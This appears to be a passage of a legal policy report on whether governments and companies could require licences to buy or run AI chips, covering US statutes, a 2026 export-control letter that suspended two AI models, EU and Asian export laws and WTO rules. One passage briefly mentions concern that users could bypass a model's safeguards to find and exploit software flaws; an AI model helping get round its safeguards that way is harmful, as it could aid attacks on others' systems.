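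Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is a more remote possibility. In a war or national emergency, it lets the President seize or close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. A processor running at nearly two billion cycles a second emits faint radio noise within the frequencies that the section covers. However, the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid at a distance of more than five miles, and ships and aircraft do not use H100s to navigate. LawAI thinks that a broader reading is conceivable but calls using the section on AI chips completely unprecedented. Even under that reading, the section is better suited to shutting down a data centre than to deciding on an ongoing basis who may run one.

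### Conditions in federal contracts

The government has more freedom to set conditions on its own purchases. Under the Procurement Act, the President can set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. Federal contracts already contain many regulatory clauses, such as reporting rules for refrigerators that use ozone-depleting chemicals. A new clause could require AI contractors to report their chip purchases and get approval before training a model on a large cluster. LawAI thinks a court would probably uphold safety conditions in AI contracts, because judges have usually required only a reasonably close connection to the Act's purpose.

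That forecast may be too optimistic. Several federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden use the Procurement Act to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they doubted that the Act allowed the President to regulate public health through purchasing. A clause protecting the model an agency was buying would be easier to defend than one governing everything the contractor did with its chips.

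The government could extend the clause by forbidding contractors to deal with companies that ignore its terms. LawAI calls this approach novel and aggressive but probably lawful. If Nvidia accepted such a clause, it might have to stop supplying developers that refused the terms. But a company can avoid the conditions by giving up federal work, and a developer that wants to keep its plans secret has the most reason to do so. A president would find it harder to impose conditions on research grants without Congress, which controls spending.

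LawAI also considers the Federal Trade Commission, which could demand safety practices in settlements with developers, and the committee that reviews foreign investments. Neither would fill the gap. Officials could use the various powers to count chips, control some imports and bind contractors, but an American developer with no federal contracts could buy chips already in the country without permission.

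### The letter that took two models off the market

Export law doesn't contain a domestic licence either, but it had a large domestic effect in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was an "is informed" letter, the kind that BIS had earlier sent to Nvidia. According to a report in News Times (2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg News, Anthropic would need a separately approved licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

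The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that hundreds of millions of people were affected.

The government appears to have worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which users asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that other public models could do the same. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the letter gave no details of the concern.

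The restrictions lasted less than three weeks:

- **18 June:** a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) questioned this new use of export law.
- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.
- **26 June:** Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He cited "significant progress" in dealing with the risks, according to Fortune (2026).
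- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

S&P Global (2026) calls the outcome a partial reversal, but Lutnick announced that neither model needed a licence any longer, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, Anthropic had promised in return, among other things, to look for security risks and address them.

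Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the letter uses two legal provisions in new ways. Lutnick cited a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation on goods that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled item, as distinct from its weights or source code. BIS had also advised cloud companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A regulation about particular countries is also an odd basis for a licence that covers every foreigner.

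The letter affected Americans because of the "deemed exports" rule. Under this rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a company can't tell its foreign users from its American ones, a licence requirement for the foreigners can lead it to block everyone.

This reasoning doesn't easily apply to chips. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, but an H100 is a physical product. A French engineer who trains a model on an H100 in Texas receives neither the chip nor its design, and the chip stays in Texas. BIS could make Nvidia obtain licences before sharing its design files with foreign engineers, but that would not stop an American developer from buying the finished chips. To control how the chips are used, BIS would have to claim that computing time is an export. It avoided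 making that claim for American data centres in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

The practical effect would also differ. A company running a consumer chatbot never learns the nationality of its millions of users, but a cloud provider renting out 10,000 H100s has a signed contract and usually knows who the customer is, so it could refuse foreign customers without cutting off American ones.

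No court ruled on the letter, and Legion dropped its case once access returned. Legion had argued that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

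Export cases have ended this way before. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an arms exporter's appeal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, after the State Department dropped its policy of denying the company licences. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) describes a dispute over computer files for 3-D printed guns in which the government likewise argued that the case was moot, because the department no longer controlled the files. Legion could perhaps have avoided dismissal, because the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) that the government must show it can't reasonably be expected to resume what it has stopped. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given challengers some useful evidence on this point when he told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had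 "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the President's voluntary process for sharing new models with officials.

Kessler also testified that the letter had not gone through formal review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, which take part in decisions on export licences. Members of both parties criticised the agency's approach at the hearing. The episode strongly suggests that a letter can get a company to cooperate quickly, but it does little to show that the letter was lawful, because a company with a new model to sell may prefer two weeks of negotiation to two years of litigation.

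### Why courts would want a clear statute

Three recent Supreme Court cases make it risky to base a domestic chip licence on an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency rely on a little-used provision to move electricity generation away from coal. It applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. The Court also counted against the agency the fact that Congress had considered similar measures and not passed them.

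A domestic chip licence would fit that description well, because it would give officials control over who could compete in a major industry under statutes written decades before the industry existed. Congress has been debating bills on AI permits but has not passed them. Mark and Scher base their view that even a scheme for approving models needs new legislation on this doctrine. A permit to own the underlying hardware would affect more companies and uses, so it would need a clear statute at least as much.

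*Loper Bright* (2024) ended the deference that courts had given to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes since *Chevron* (1984). If BIS read "allocate" in the DPA as "license", a judge might find its reasoning persuasive but wouldn't have to accept it. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and then the court checks that the agency has stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. A new statute could therefore let BIS adjust the TPP threshold each year without asking Congress to vote on every new chip.

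The third case, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), concerned tariffs the President imposed under IEEPA. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts and two others also relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to relax it for emergencies or foreign affairs. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A majority therefore agreed that general words in an emergency statute have limits, but not that the major questions doctrine applies to a president's emergency powers.

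A licence requirement for importing chips could survive *Learning Resources*, if the threat really came from abroad. The case concerned tariffs, which are a kind of tax, and the Constitution leaves taxes to Congress, whereas IEEPA expressly mentions licences. The decision is a bigger obstacle to a president who tries to base a permanent licensing system on the DPA's power to allocate, or to treat a data centre as a radio device.

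Defenders of executive action reply that Congress wrote the DPA broadly because it couldn't foresee every emergency, and has renewed the Act dozens of times knowing how broad it is. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess a president about national security. This argument might persuade a court to accept a six-month allocation of chips during an actual attack, but it would be much less convincing for a permit that every large developer needed indefinitely. Even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown* (1952) that President Truman couldn't seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. The DPA then contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

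### What Congress would have to write

A licensing statute would need at least nine parts. The choices below make up one possible version for large clusters, with a limit of 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP.

| Part | A workable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | Data-centre accelerators, once a company owns or rents more than 158 million TPP in total | Spares small owners and stops large ones from splitting a cluster among sites |
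| Licensed act | Buying or renting chips beyond the limit, and running a cluster that exceeds it | A permit to buy would miss chips already in place |
| Criteria | Secure storage of model weights, truthful ownership records, compliance with safety rules on training | Gives officials no ground for refusing a company they dislike |
| Agency | BIS, with technical advice from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | BIS already classifies chips and reviews licences |
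| Deadline | A reasoned decision in 60 days, with one extension of 30 days | Prevents refusal by delay |
| Appeal | Fast review by a federal appeals court | ECRA leaves exporters with little access to the courts |
| Inspection | Access to records and sites, with a chance to object first | Helps the search powers survive a Fourth Amendment challenge |
| Penalties | Civil fines based on the value of the computing; prison only for wilful violations | The DPA's $10,000 fine wouldn't deter a large developer |
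| Chips already owned | Registration in 90 days, with a right to keep running them until a decision | Protects owners who bought lawfully |

Congress would also have to decide what happens if BIS misses the deadline. If silence counted as approval, an understaffed agency might let a dangerous cluster through, and if it counted as refusal, the deadline wouldn't protect developers. A court order requiring BIS to decide within a week would be a reasonable compromise, since the developer would still have to wait but the agency couldn't stall for long.

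It is also not obvious which agency should issue the licences. BIS knows the hardware, but it is used to acting by private letter and with few of the usual duties to consult the public. A new office would avoid those habits but could take years to hire enough engineers. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. A statute could partly solve this problem by setting the first threshold and letting the agency change it within stated bounds.

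No bill appears to propose licences for chips used inside the United States yet. The Ban Superintelligence Act and the MONITOR Act don't create licences for hardware, and the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad. H.R. 7688 would make Title I harder to use for a domestic licence.

### Free speech

Even if a statute clearly granted the power, courts would still ask whether the Constitution allows it. Mark and Scher say that the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware and probably doesn't cover model weights, but that it probably does protect the algorithms developers write. One reason to treat weights differently from source code, according to LawAI, is that people can read source code but not weights, which instruct a computer and communicate nothing to people.

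The best-known precedent comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and an academic paper about it. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence. A federal court in California held that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. An appeals court later agreed about source code but expressly did not rule on object code, the version that only a machine reads. Its ruling isn't binding precedent. *Bernstein* would help someone who needed permission to publish a training algorithm, but not someone who needed permission to buy 20,000 processors.

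A developer could make a better argument from *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. Like chips, paper and ink aren't speech, but the state had singled out the press. If officials refused chips to a company because they disliked its chatbot's political answers, the fact that chips are physical goods wouldn't make the refusal lawful. A licence based on computing capacity and data centre security would be much easier to defend in court, because it would apply equally to a company training a weather model.

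The law is less certain if BIS must also approve what the developer plans to train. Mark and Scher believe that courts would accept such approval as an "administrative" restraint with procedural safeguards, even if making a model counted as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly, carry the burden of proof, and submit to quick review by a judge. The deadline and appeal in the table would meet part of this standard. Congress might also have to make BIS prove that a proposed training run is dangerous, instead of asking the developer to disprove it.

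### Fair procedure and compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. Mark and Scher consider the due process risks of an approval scheme negligible, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company applying to buy its first large cluster has no property right in a licence unless the statute promises one to everyone who meets the criteria. If a company already runs a cluster, it has property to lose, and a court would expect the agency to follow more extensive procedures before shutting the cluster down.

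In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington applied due process to a national security order. President Obama had ordered a company owned by two Chinese citizens to sell four wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy training area in Oregon. The court held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, but it didn't require the government to reveal classified evidence. A chip agency could meet this standard with a written summary and a short hearing. In a real emergency, it could hold the hearing soon after the shutdown. A letter like Anthropic's, which took effect immediately and gave no specific reasons, would be vulnerable to a court challenge if it were used to switch off chips that an American company owned.

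The Fifth Amendment also requires fair payment when the government takes private property for public use. The government would almost certainly have to pay for any chips it confiscated. In *Horne* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it made them hand over. But a rule that limits what owners may do with their property usually requires no payment, even if it costs them a great deal. In *Hadacheck* (1915), the Court upheld a ban on making bricks in part of Los Angeles, although the brickmaker claimed that it cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

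Suppose a developer bought 10,000 H100s for $250 million, and BIS then refused it permission to run more than half of them. If the developer could sell the other half for $75 million, it would lose at most $50 million on those chips, or 20 per cent of what it paid for the whole cluster. A court hearing a claim for compensation would consider the loss, what the developer could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the rule. It would probably reject the claim, since the developer could still run 5,000 chips and recover much of the value of the rest.

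A law that made every chip above the limit permanently unusable and barred owners from selling it would be harder to defend. The government could cite the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster. Owners had to destroy or surrender them without payment, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim for compensation in 2021. But the court reasoned that machine-gun law had always limited what those owners could keep, and no comparable law applies to owners of H100s. The Supreme Court also said in *Lucas* (1992) that owners of personal property should expect regulation to make it worthless in some cases. The Court was referring mainly to goods for sale, so the remark helps the government less when the owner uses the chips to run a business.

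Congress could avoid most of these claims by letting owners sell or rent out their surplus chips, or by paying for any they had to switch off. It could also license only new purchases and impose only a reporting duty on existing clusters. This would be cheaper and less likely to end up in court, but it would give the companies with the most chips a permanent advantage over new competitors and leave the largest existing clusters unlicensed.

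## Legal powers outside the United States

Several other governments can require a licence to export AI chips, and the EU now does so. No government appears to have published a law requiring a licence to buy or run the chips domestically, although China has come close through instructions to its own companies. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, is a good starting point for comparing these powers. It found that US allies generally could control advanced chips if they wanted to, but lacked the tools that extend American controls abroad, such as the foreign direct product rule. Some of its findings are already out of date, especially on the EU.

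### The EU's common list

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, sets licensing rules for exports of dual-use items (civilian goods that also have military uses). It rests on the EU's power over trade with other countries, so it covers goods that leave or cross the EU but not their use inside it. An exporter needs a licence for anything on the common list in Annex I, and national authorities decide on applications. The European Commission updates the list unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects.

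At the time of CSIS's analysis, the Commission admitted that it could not legally adopt uniform controls of the EU's own. It could add an item to the EU's control list only if the member states had accepted an international commitment to control it, usually through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees on export control lists for arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. CSIS estimated that adding an item could take up to three years.

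The Commission got around this in 2025. On 23 May, all the member states told it they had accepted further commitments, which it used to create EU-only entries, including one for AI chips. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), that entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, including the H100. A second update, in force since 20 November 2026, adds data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Nvidia's older A100, with a TPP of about 5,000 and a density of about 6, falls in the new band, but the H20 is still outside it.

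The legal basis for these entries is open to argument. The Dual-Use Regulation ties changes in the list to commitments under the international regimes or treaties. The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) therefore describe the new commitments as ones that the member states accepted "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". An exporter could argue that Wassenaar never adopted these commitments, and that only the EU legislature can add items on any other basis. Parliament and the Council could have blocked both updates but didn't. Their inaction doesn't give the Commission a power it lacks, but it would probably make a court reluctant to rule that the Commission exceeded its powers.

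In practice the control applies mostly to resale, since almost nobody makes AI chips in Europe. A German cloud company that wants to send used H100s to Malaysia needs a licence from the German authorities and, under the November 2026 rule, usually one from BIS as well. It can generally rely on a standing EU authorisation for exports to Japan, the UK, the US and a few other close partners. The EU can't make member states refuse a licence. As CSIS points out, a national government could approve every application it receives, and the Commission has no power to investigate or prosecute exporters.

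### What member states can add

Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 lets other member states require licences for items on its published list. If an Italian exporter wants to ship a chip that only Finland has listed, Italian officials can require a licence by informing the exporter that the chip may be used in a way that threatens public security or human rights. This resembles an "is informed" letter from BIS, except that another government must have listed the item first.

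In July 2026 the Commission published three such lists, from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Finnish list covers high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs, according to Lester (2026), *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*. Finland adopted its list in September 2024, over a year before the EU controlled AI chips. The United States responded within days by letting American exporters ship matching items to Finland without individual licences, according to *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2024).

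Under the Finnish statute published by Finlex, the foreign ministry can require a licence for any dual-use item outside the control list if it may be intended for a use that significantly endangers public or national security. An official worried about an AI model for cyberattacks wouldn't have to link it to a military. CSIS found that the end-use controls of the allies it surveyed, which didn't include Finland, covered little beyond weapons of mass destruction and military uses.

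Member states also have different rules for exporters who suspect misuse. A table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Italy, Sweden and Finland require a licence if the exporter has grounds to suspect certain dangerous uses, while Germany, France and the Netherlands don't. A smuggler can export through whichever member state has the weakest rule, because goods move freely within the EU.

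### A licence for chips used in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, and it lets the Commission order a provider to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. It doesn't require anyone in the EU to get permission to buy or run chips, however large the cluster.

A new EU licence would need a legal basis in the treaties. The most likely one is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. That power is limited. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did not help trade between member states. The treaties also leave national security to national governments. A chip licence would therefore be easier to defend if several countries had begun to adopt conflicting licences, because an EU law would then remove obstacles to trade.

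The licence would then have to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary. The Court usually overturns EU legislation on this ground only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. It is stricter with a single member state that restricts goods from the others. In *Canal Satélite Digital* (2002), Spain required companies to register, and get approval for, the decoders used for digital television. The Court held that such a scheme needs objective criteria that companies know in advance, and that prior approval is necessary only if later checks would come too late to work. The argument for licensing chips is similar. A government could meet this test for a cluster able to train a model that thieves could copy within hours, but it would struggle to show that a hospital's eight GPUs need prior approval.

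The right to property is a smaller obstacle. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires compensation when the state deprives someone of property but lets legislators regulate its use in the general interest. In *Hauer* (1979), the Court upheld a temporary ban on planting new vines, although it stopped a landowner from using her land as she wished. A cap on new clusters looks similar to that ban. An order to destroy chips already bought would be a deprivation, and the EU would probably have to pay compensation.

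### The United Kingdom

British ministers license exports under the Export Control Act 2002, which covers goods leaving the country, transfers of technology, and trade that people in Britain arrange between foreign countries. A schedule to the Act lists the harms that can justify a control, including damage to national security, terrorism and serious crime. Ministers can add items without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2024, for example, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* introduced controls on circuits designed to work at very low temperatures, whatever their destination. Ministers could control AI chips in the same way.

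The Act does little to control a company that imports 10,000 H100s and runs them in Wales, because nothing leaves the country. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is closer to a domestic power, because it lets ministers review and block the acquisition of an asset, including movable property, if the deal creates a risk to national security. But buyers don't have to notify the government of asset purchases, so this power is a veto rather than a licence under the test in the first section. Ministers would also have to assess each purchase separately.

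In Britain, a general licence would need an Act of Parliament. The courts couldn't strike the Act down, but they could declare it incompatible with the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Where the chips and the machines come from

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in principle do more than anyone except the United States to limit the supply of AI chips. CSIS found that all four can control exports of items that are not on the multilateral lists.

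| Place | Main contribution | Main legal basis | Use beyond the multilateral lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Leading chips | Foreign Trade Act, Article 13 | Licences for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment sent to China |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Strategic Goods Decree, with Article 9 of the EU regulation | Several rounds of controls on chipmaking equipment since 2023 |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, Articles 25 and 48 | Controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, then further additions |
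| South Korea | Fast memory | Foreign Trade Act, Article 19 | None by March 2025, though a 2024 amendment allows it |

The Korean amendment is narrower than the other powers. It lets the trade ministry control items covered by "equivalent" multilateral cooperation outside the four established regimes. This seems to require that other countries control the items too. South Korea also has an industrial secrets law that requires companies to get approval to export any of 76 listed technologies. That law protects know-how, such as how to make the memory in an AI accelerator, rather than the finished chips.

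Dutch and Japanese ministers describe their controls as neutral between countries. The Dutch government weighs the product, the user and the destination in each case, whereas BIS has a presumption of denial for many exports to China. Neutral rules are easier to reconcile with the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, which forbids measures aimed at particular states. They also let officials approve sales to China that BIS would refuse.

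A bigger weakness is that these controls generally end at the border. When Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 for certain chipmaking chemicals sent to South Korea, Japanese firms legally moved production to subsidiaries there. Taiwan would have the same difficulty with AI chips. It could require a licence for every H100 that left the island, but if a buyer in Singapore sent the chips on to China, Taiwanese law would offer nothing comparable to the American control on re-exports. Delay also weakens controls. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023 and put them into effect that July and September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by CSIS.

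The CSIS study found that no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip firms, but Taiwan has since become bolder. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers. That September, during a dispute over the status of its office in South Africa, it announced that exporters would need approval to send chips there, then suspended the plan within days. The plan had no link to weapons, so the lack of controls on AI chips probably has more to do with politics than with law.

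The Netherlands also has a strong domestic power, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which lets a minister intervene to keep essential goods available in an emergency. In September 2025 the economy minister used it to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. The minister suspended the order seven weeks later, after China had blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. Like the US Defense Production Act, it is a law about shortages, so it is an awkward basis for a safety licence.

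### Malaysia and the chips it receives

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required exporters to get a permit to send high-performance AI chips of US origin, which American law already covers, out of the country or through it. This requirement adds to older controls under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The permit is meant to address smuggling, but nobody needs one to import chips, run them or rent them to a Chinese company.

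The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, faced that limit in November 2026, when reporters asked him about Speedmatrix, the local unit of Megaspeed. He said that if companies buy GPUs for their own data centres, "I cannot see what law" the government could use to investigate them (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Twelve days later, he described checks on the company by several agencies (*Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

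Malaysia's planned disclosure law would supply some of the missing information. It would apply only to GPUs under US export control, so BIS would in effect change the law's scope whenever it changed a threshold. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

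The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked Washington for a list of the importers. Data centre operators that rent out floor space and power may never learn who uses their tenants' machines, and many operators have signed confidentiality agreements. Electricity records would help identify a building that imported thousands of chips but draws hardly any power, though they can't show how many accelerators a busy building contains.

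### China's export law and its control over buyers

China has the broadest powers outside the United States. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the commerce ministry require a licence for unlisted items whose use could endanger national security or national interests, terms the law barely defines. A regulation in force since December 2024 added a list of restricted foreign companies and, in Article 49, a power over goods made abroad with Chinese technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. In July 2026 the ministry used these laws against 14 European organisations in response to EU sanctions. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the order also forbids people outside China from passing Chinese dual-use goods to those organisations. China could require licences for its AI chips without a new statute, but for now it gains more leverage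 from the minerals that foreign chipmakers need.

Chinese regulators have used domestic law to question the security of imported chips. On 31 July 2025, weeks after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and supply documents. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and pointed to calls in the US Congress for chips with tracking functions. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch. The inquiry still showed that a US requirement for location checks could give China legal grounds to keep the chips out.

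The press then reported that officials had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and, in September 2025, had told the largest technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026 customs officers reportedly turned away H200 chips, and some large buyers later received conditional approval. If those reports are right, Chinese companies need permission to buy American accelerators, under something close to a domestic licensing system with no published criteria, deadline or appeal.

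China could formalize the system. Its Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to submit purchases that may affect national security for review, and in 2023 regulators used this procedure to stop such operators from buying products from Micron, the American memory maker. The recent instructions seem intended to support Huawei and other domestic suppliers. They don't restrict how many chips a Chinese developer may own or what it may train.

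### Whether trade law allows a chip licence

Nearly all these governments belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main treaty on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI bans restrictions on imports and exports other than duties, taxes and charges, and it lists export licences as one form of restriction. Licences that officials grant automatically are usually acceptable, but those they can refuse aren't, unless an exception applies.

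In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had breached Article XI by taking up to three months to issue export licences for chips. The panel also held that informal guidance to companies could count as a restriction if the government gave them enough reason to follow it. On that reasoning, licence applications that BIS leaves unanswered and unwritten instructions from Beijing are both restrictions.

A licence to own or run chips applies inside a country rather than at its border, so the main rule for it is Article III of the GATT, which requires a country to treat imported goods no less favourably than its own. A licence that applied equally to chips from any country would probably comply. Renting out computing power is a service, so it falls under a separate WTO agreement, which has a similar security exception.

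That exception, Article XXI, lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including when trade directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment and in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels disagree. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), which arose from the conflict with Ukraine, the panel held that it could decide objectively whether an emergency existed. If one did, the government had wide discretion over what was necessary, provided that it acted in good faith and the measure was plausibly connected to the threat. The panel ruled in Russia's favour. In December 2022 other panels rejected the United States' use of the exception to defend its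 steel and aluminium tariffs, because tensions over the world's surplus steel were not grave enough to be such an emergency.

US licences for chips bound for China have a fair chance of being upheld under these rulings. The clause on military supply may apply because the Chinese military can use the chips, and relations are tense enough that the United States could argue there is an emergency. China began a WTO complaint in December 2022 about the controls introduced that October, but no panel appears to have ruled on it. A worldwide licence requirement meant to prevent accidents or loss of control would be much harder to defend. It would cover countries such as Germany, with which the United States has no emergency in relations, and the danger from a badly designed model doesn't depend on supplying a military.

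A safety licence would fit better under Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human life or health as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily between countries. In 2007, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres protected health, but ruled against Brazil because it had exempted its regional trading partners. The United States would have a similar problem if it required a licence to export large clusters on safety grounds while American companies could buy them freely. A domestic licence on the same terms would therefore strengthen the legal case for a safety-based export licence.

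Losing a World Trade Organization dispute would have limited consequences for now, because the losing government can appeal the panel's ruling to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. An appeal can therefore leave the dispute unresolved indefinitely.

### When an American licence conflicts with local law

The clearest precedent for a conflict between US export law and an ally's law is from 1982, when President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American technology, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. A court in The Hague ordered one such subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, to deliver its goods anyway, because the court found no basis in international law for the American claim to control a Dutch company. The British government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid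 several firms from complying with the ban. Reagan withdrew the measures within months.

European governments have not reacted that way to chip controls. The EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR. A Dutch data centre can therefore follow BIS's rules, and it needs Nvidia's next generation of chips too badly to refuse. There is more friction over chipmaking machines. In late November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's own controls as a US bill raised the prospect of restrictions that could hit ASML, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

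Requests for information can cause more trouble, because BIS expects chip sellers to learn who owns a data centre's customers, and the names of individual owners are personal data under EU law. A European operator can usually justify collecting these names, but giving them to a US agency is harder to justify. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign official's demand isn't enforceable without an international agreement, so the operator needs another legal ground for the transfer. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that American inspections inside foreign data centres would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty. A draft rule that spring might have made such inspections routine. US officials can't search a building in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's consent, but an operator can agree by contract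 to give them access to its site and records, and BIS can make that agreement a condition of supply.

Chinese law creates the most direct conflict. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and the victims can sue in Chinese courts. In May 2025 the commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce American guidance against Huawei's AI chips might be breaking this law. The Japanese operator in the earlier example, whose Chinese customer wants 900 H100s, could thus face a BIS penalty for supplying them without a licence and a lawsuit in China for refusing. The lawsuit is a concern only for operators with staff or assets in China, such as a global cloud company with offices in Shanghai. Lawyers for such a company would probably advise it to cite a shortage of capacity in its refusal letter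 and not mention BIS.

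## Licences imposed by companies

A company that controls something AI developers need can require them to get its approval for access, in any country where it has customers. Companies already attach many conditions to chips and computing time, mostly to protect their revenue, and they could add safety conditions to the same contracts. How far a company could go depends mainly on whether the customer owns the chips and whether the company acts alone or with its rivals.

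### Terms that already apply

Nvidia sells GeForce graphics cards to gamers and accelerators such as the H100 to data centres. To use either, the customer needs a driver, the program through which a computer's operating system controls the chip. Nvidia's driver agreement of February 2025 excludes data centres from the licence for GeForce drivers, presumably so that they buy its more expensive accelerators. An H100 at $25,000 costs roughly five times as much per unit of TPP as the RTX 4090, a GeForce card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 and has a TPP of about 5,300.

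*NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the GPU cloud company Lambda, dates the ban to November 2017 and points out that Nvidia didn't define "datacenter". Nvidia's separate licence for GeForce software makes an exception for blockchain processing, so the company has already granted permission by type of use, as a safety licence would have to.

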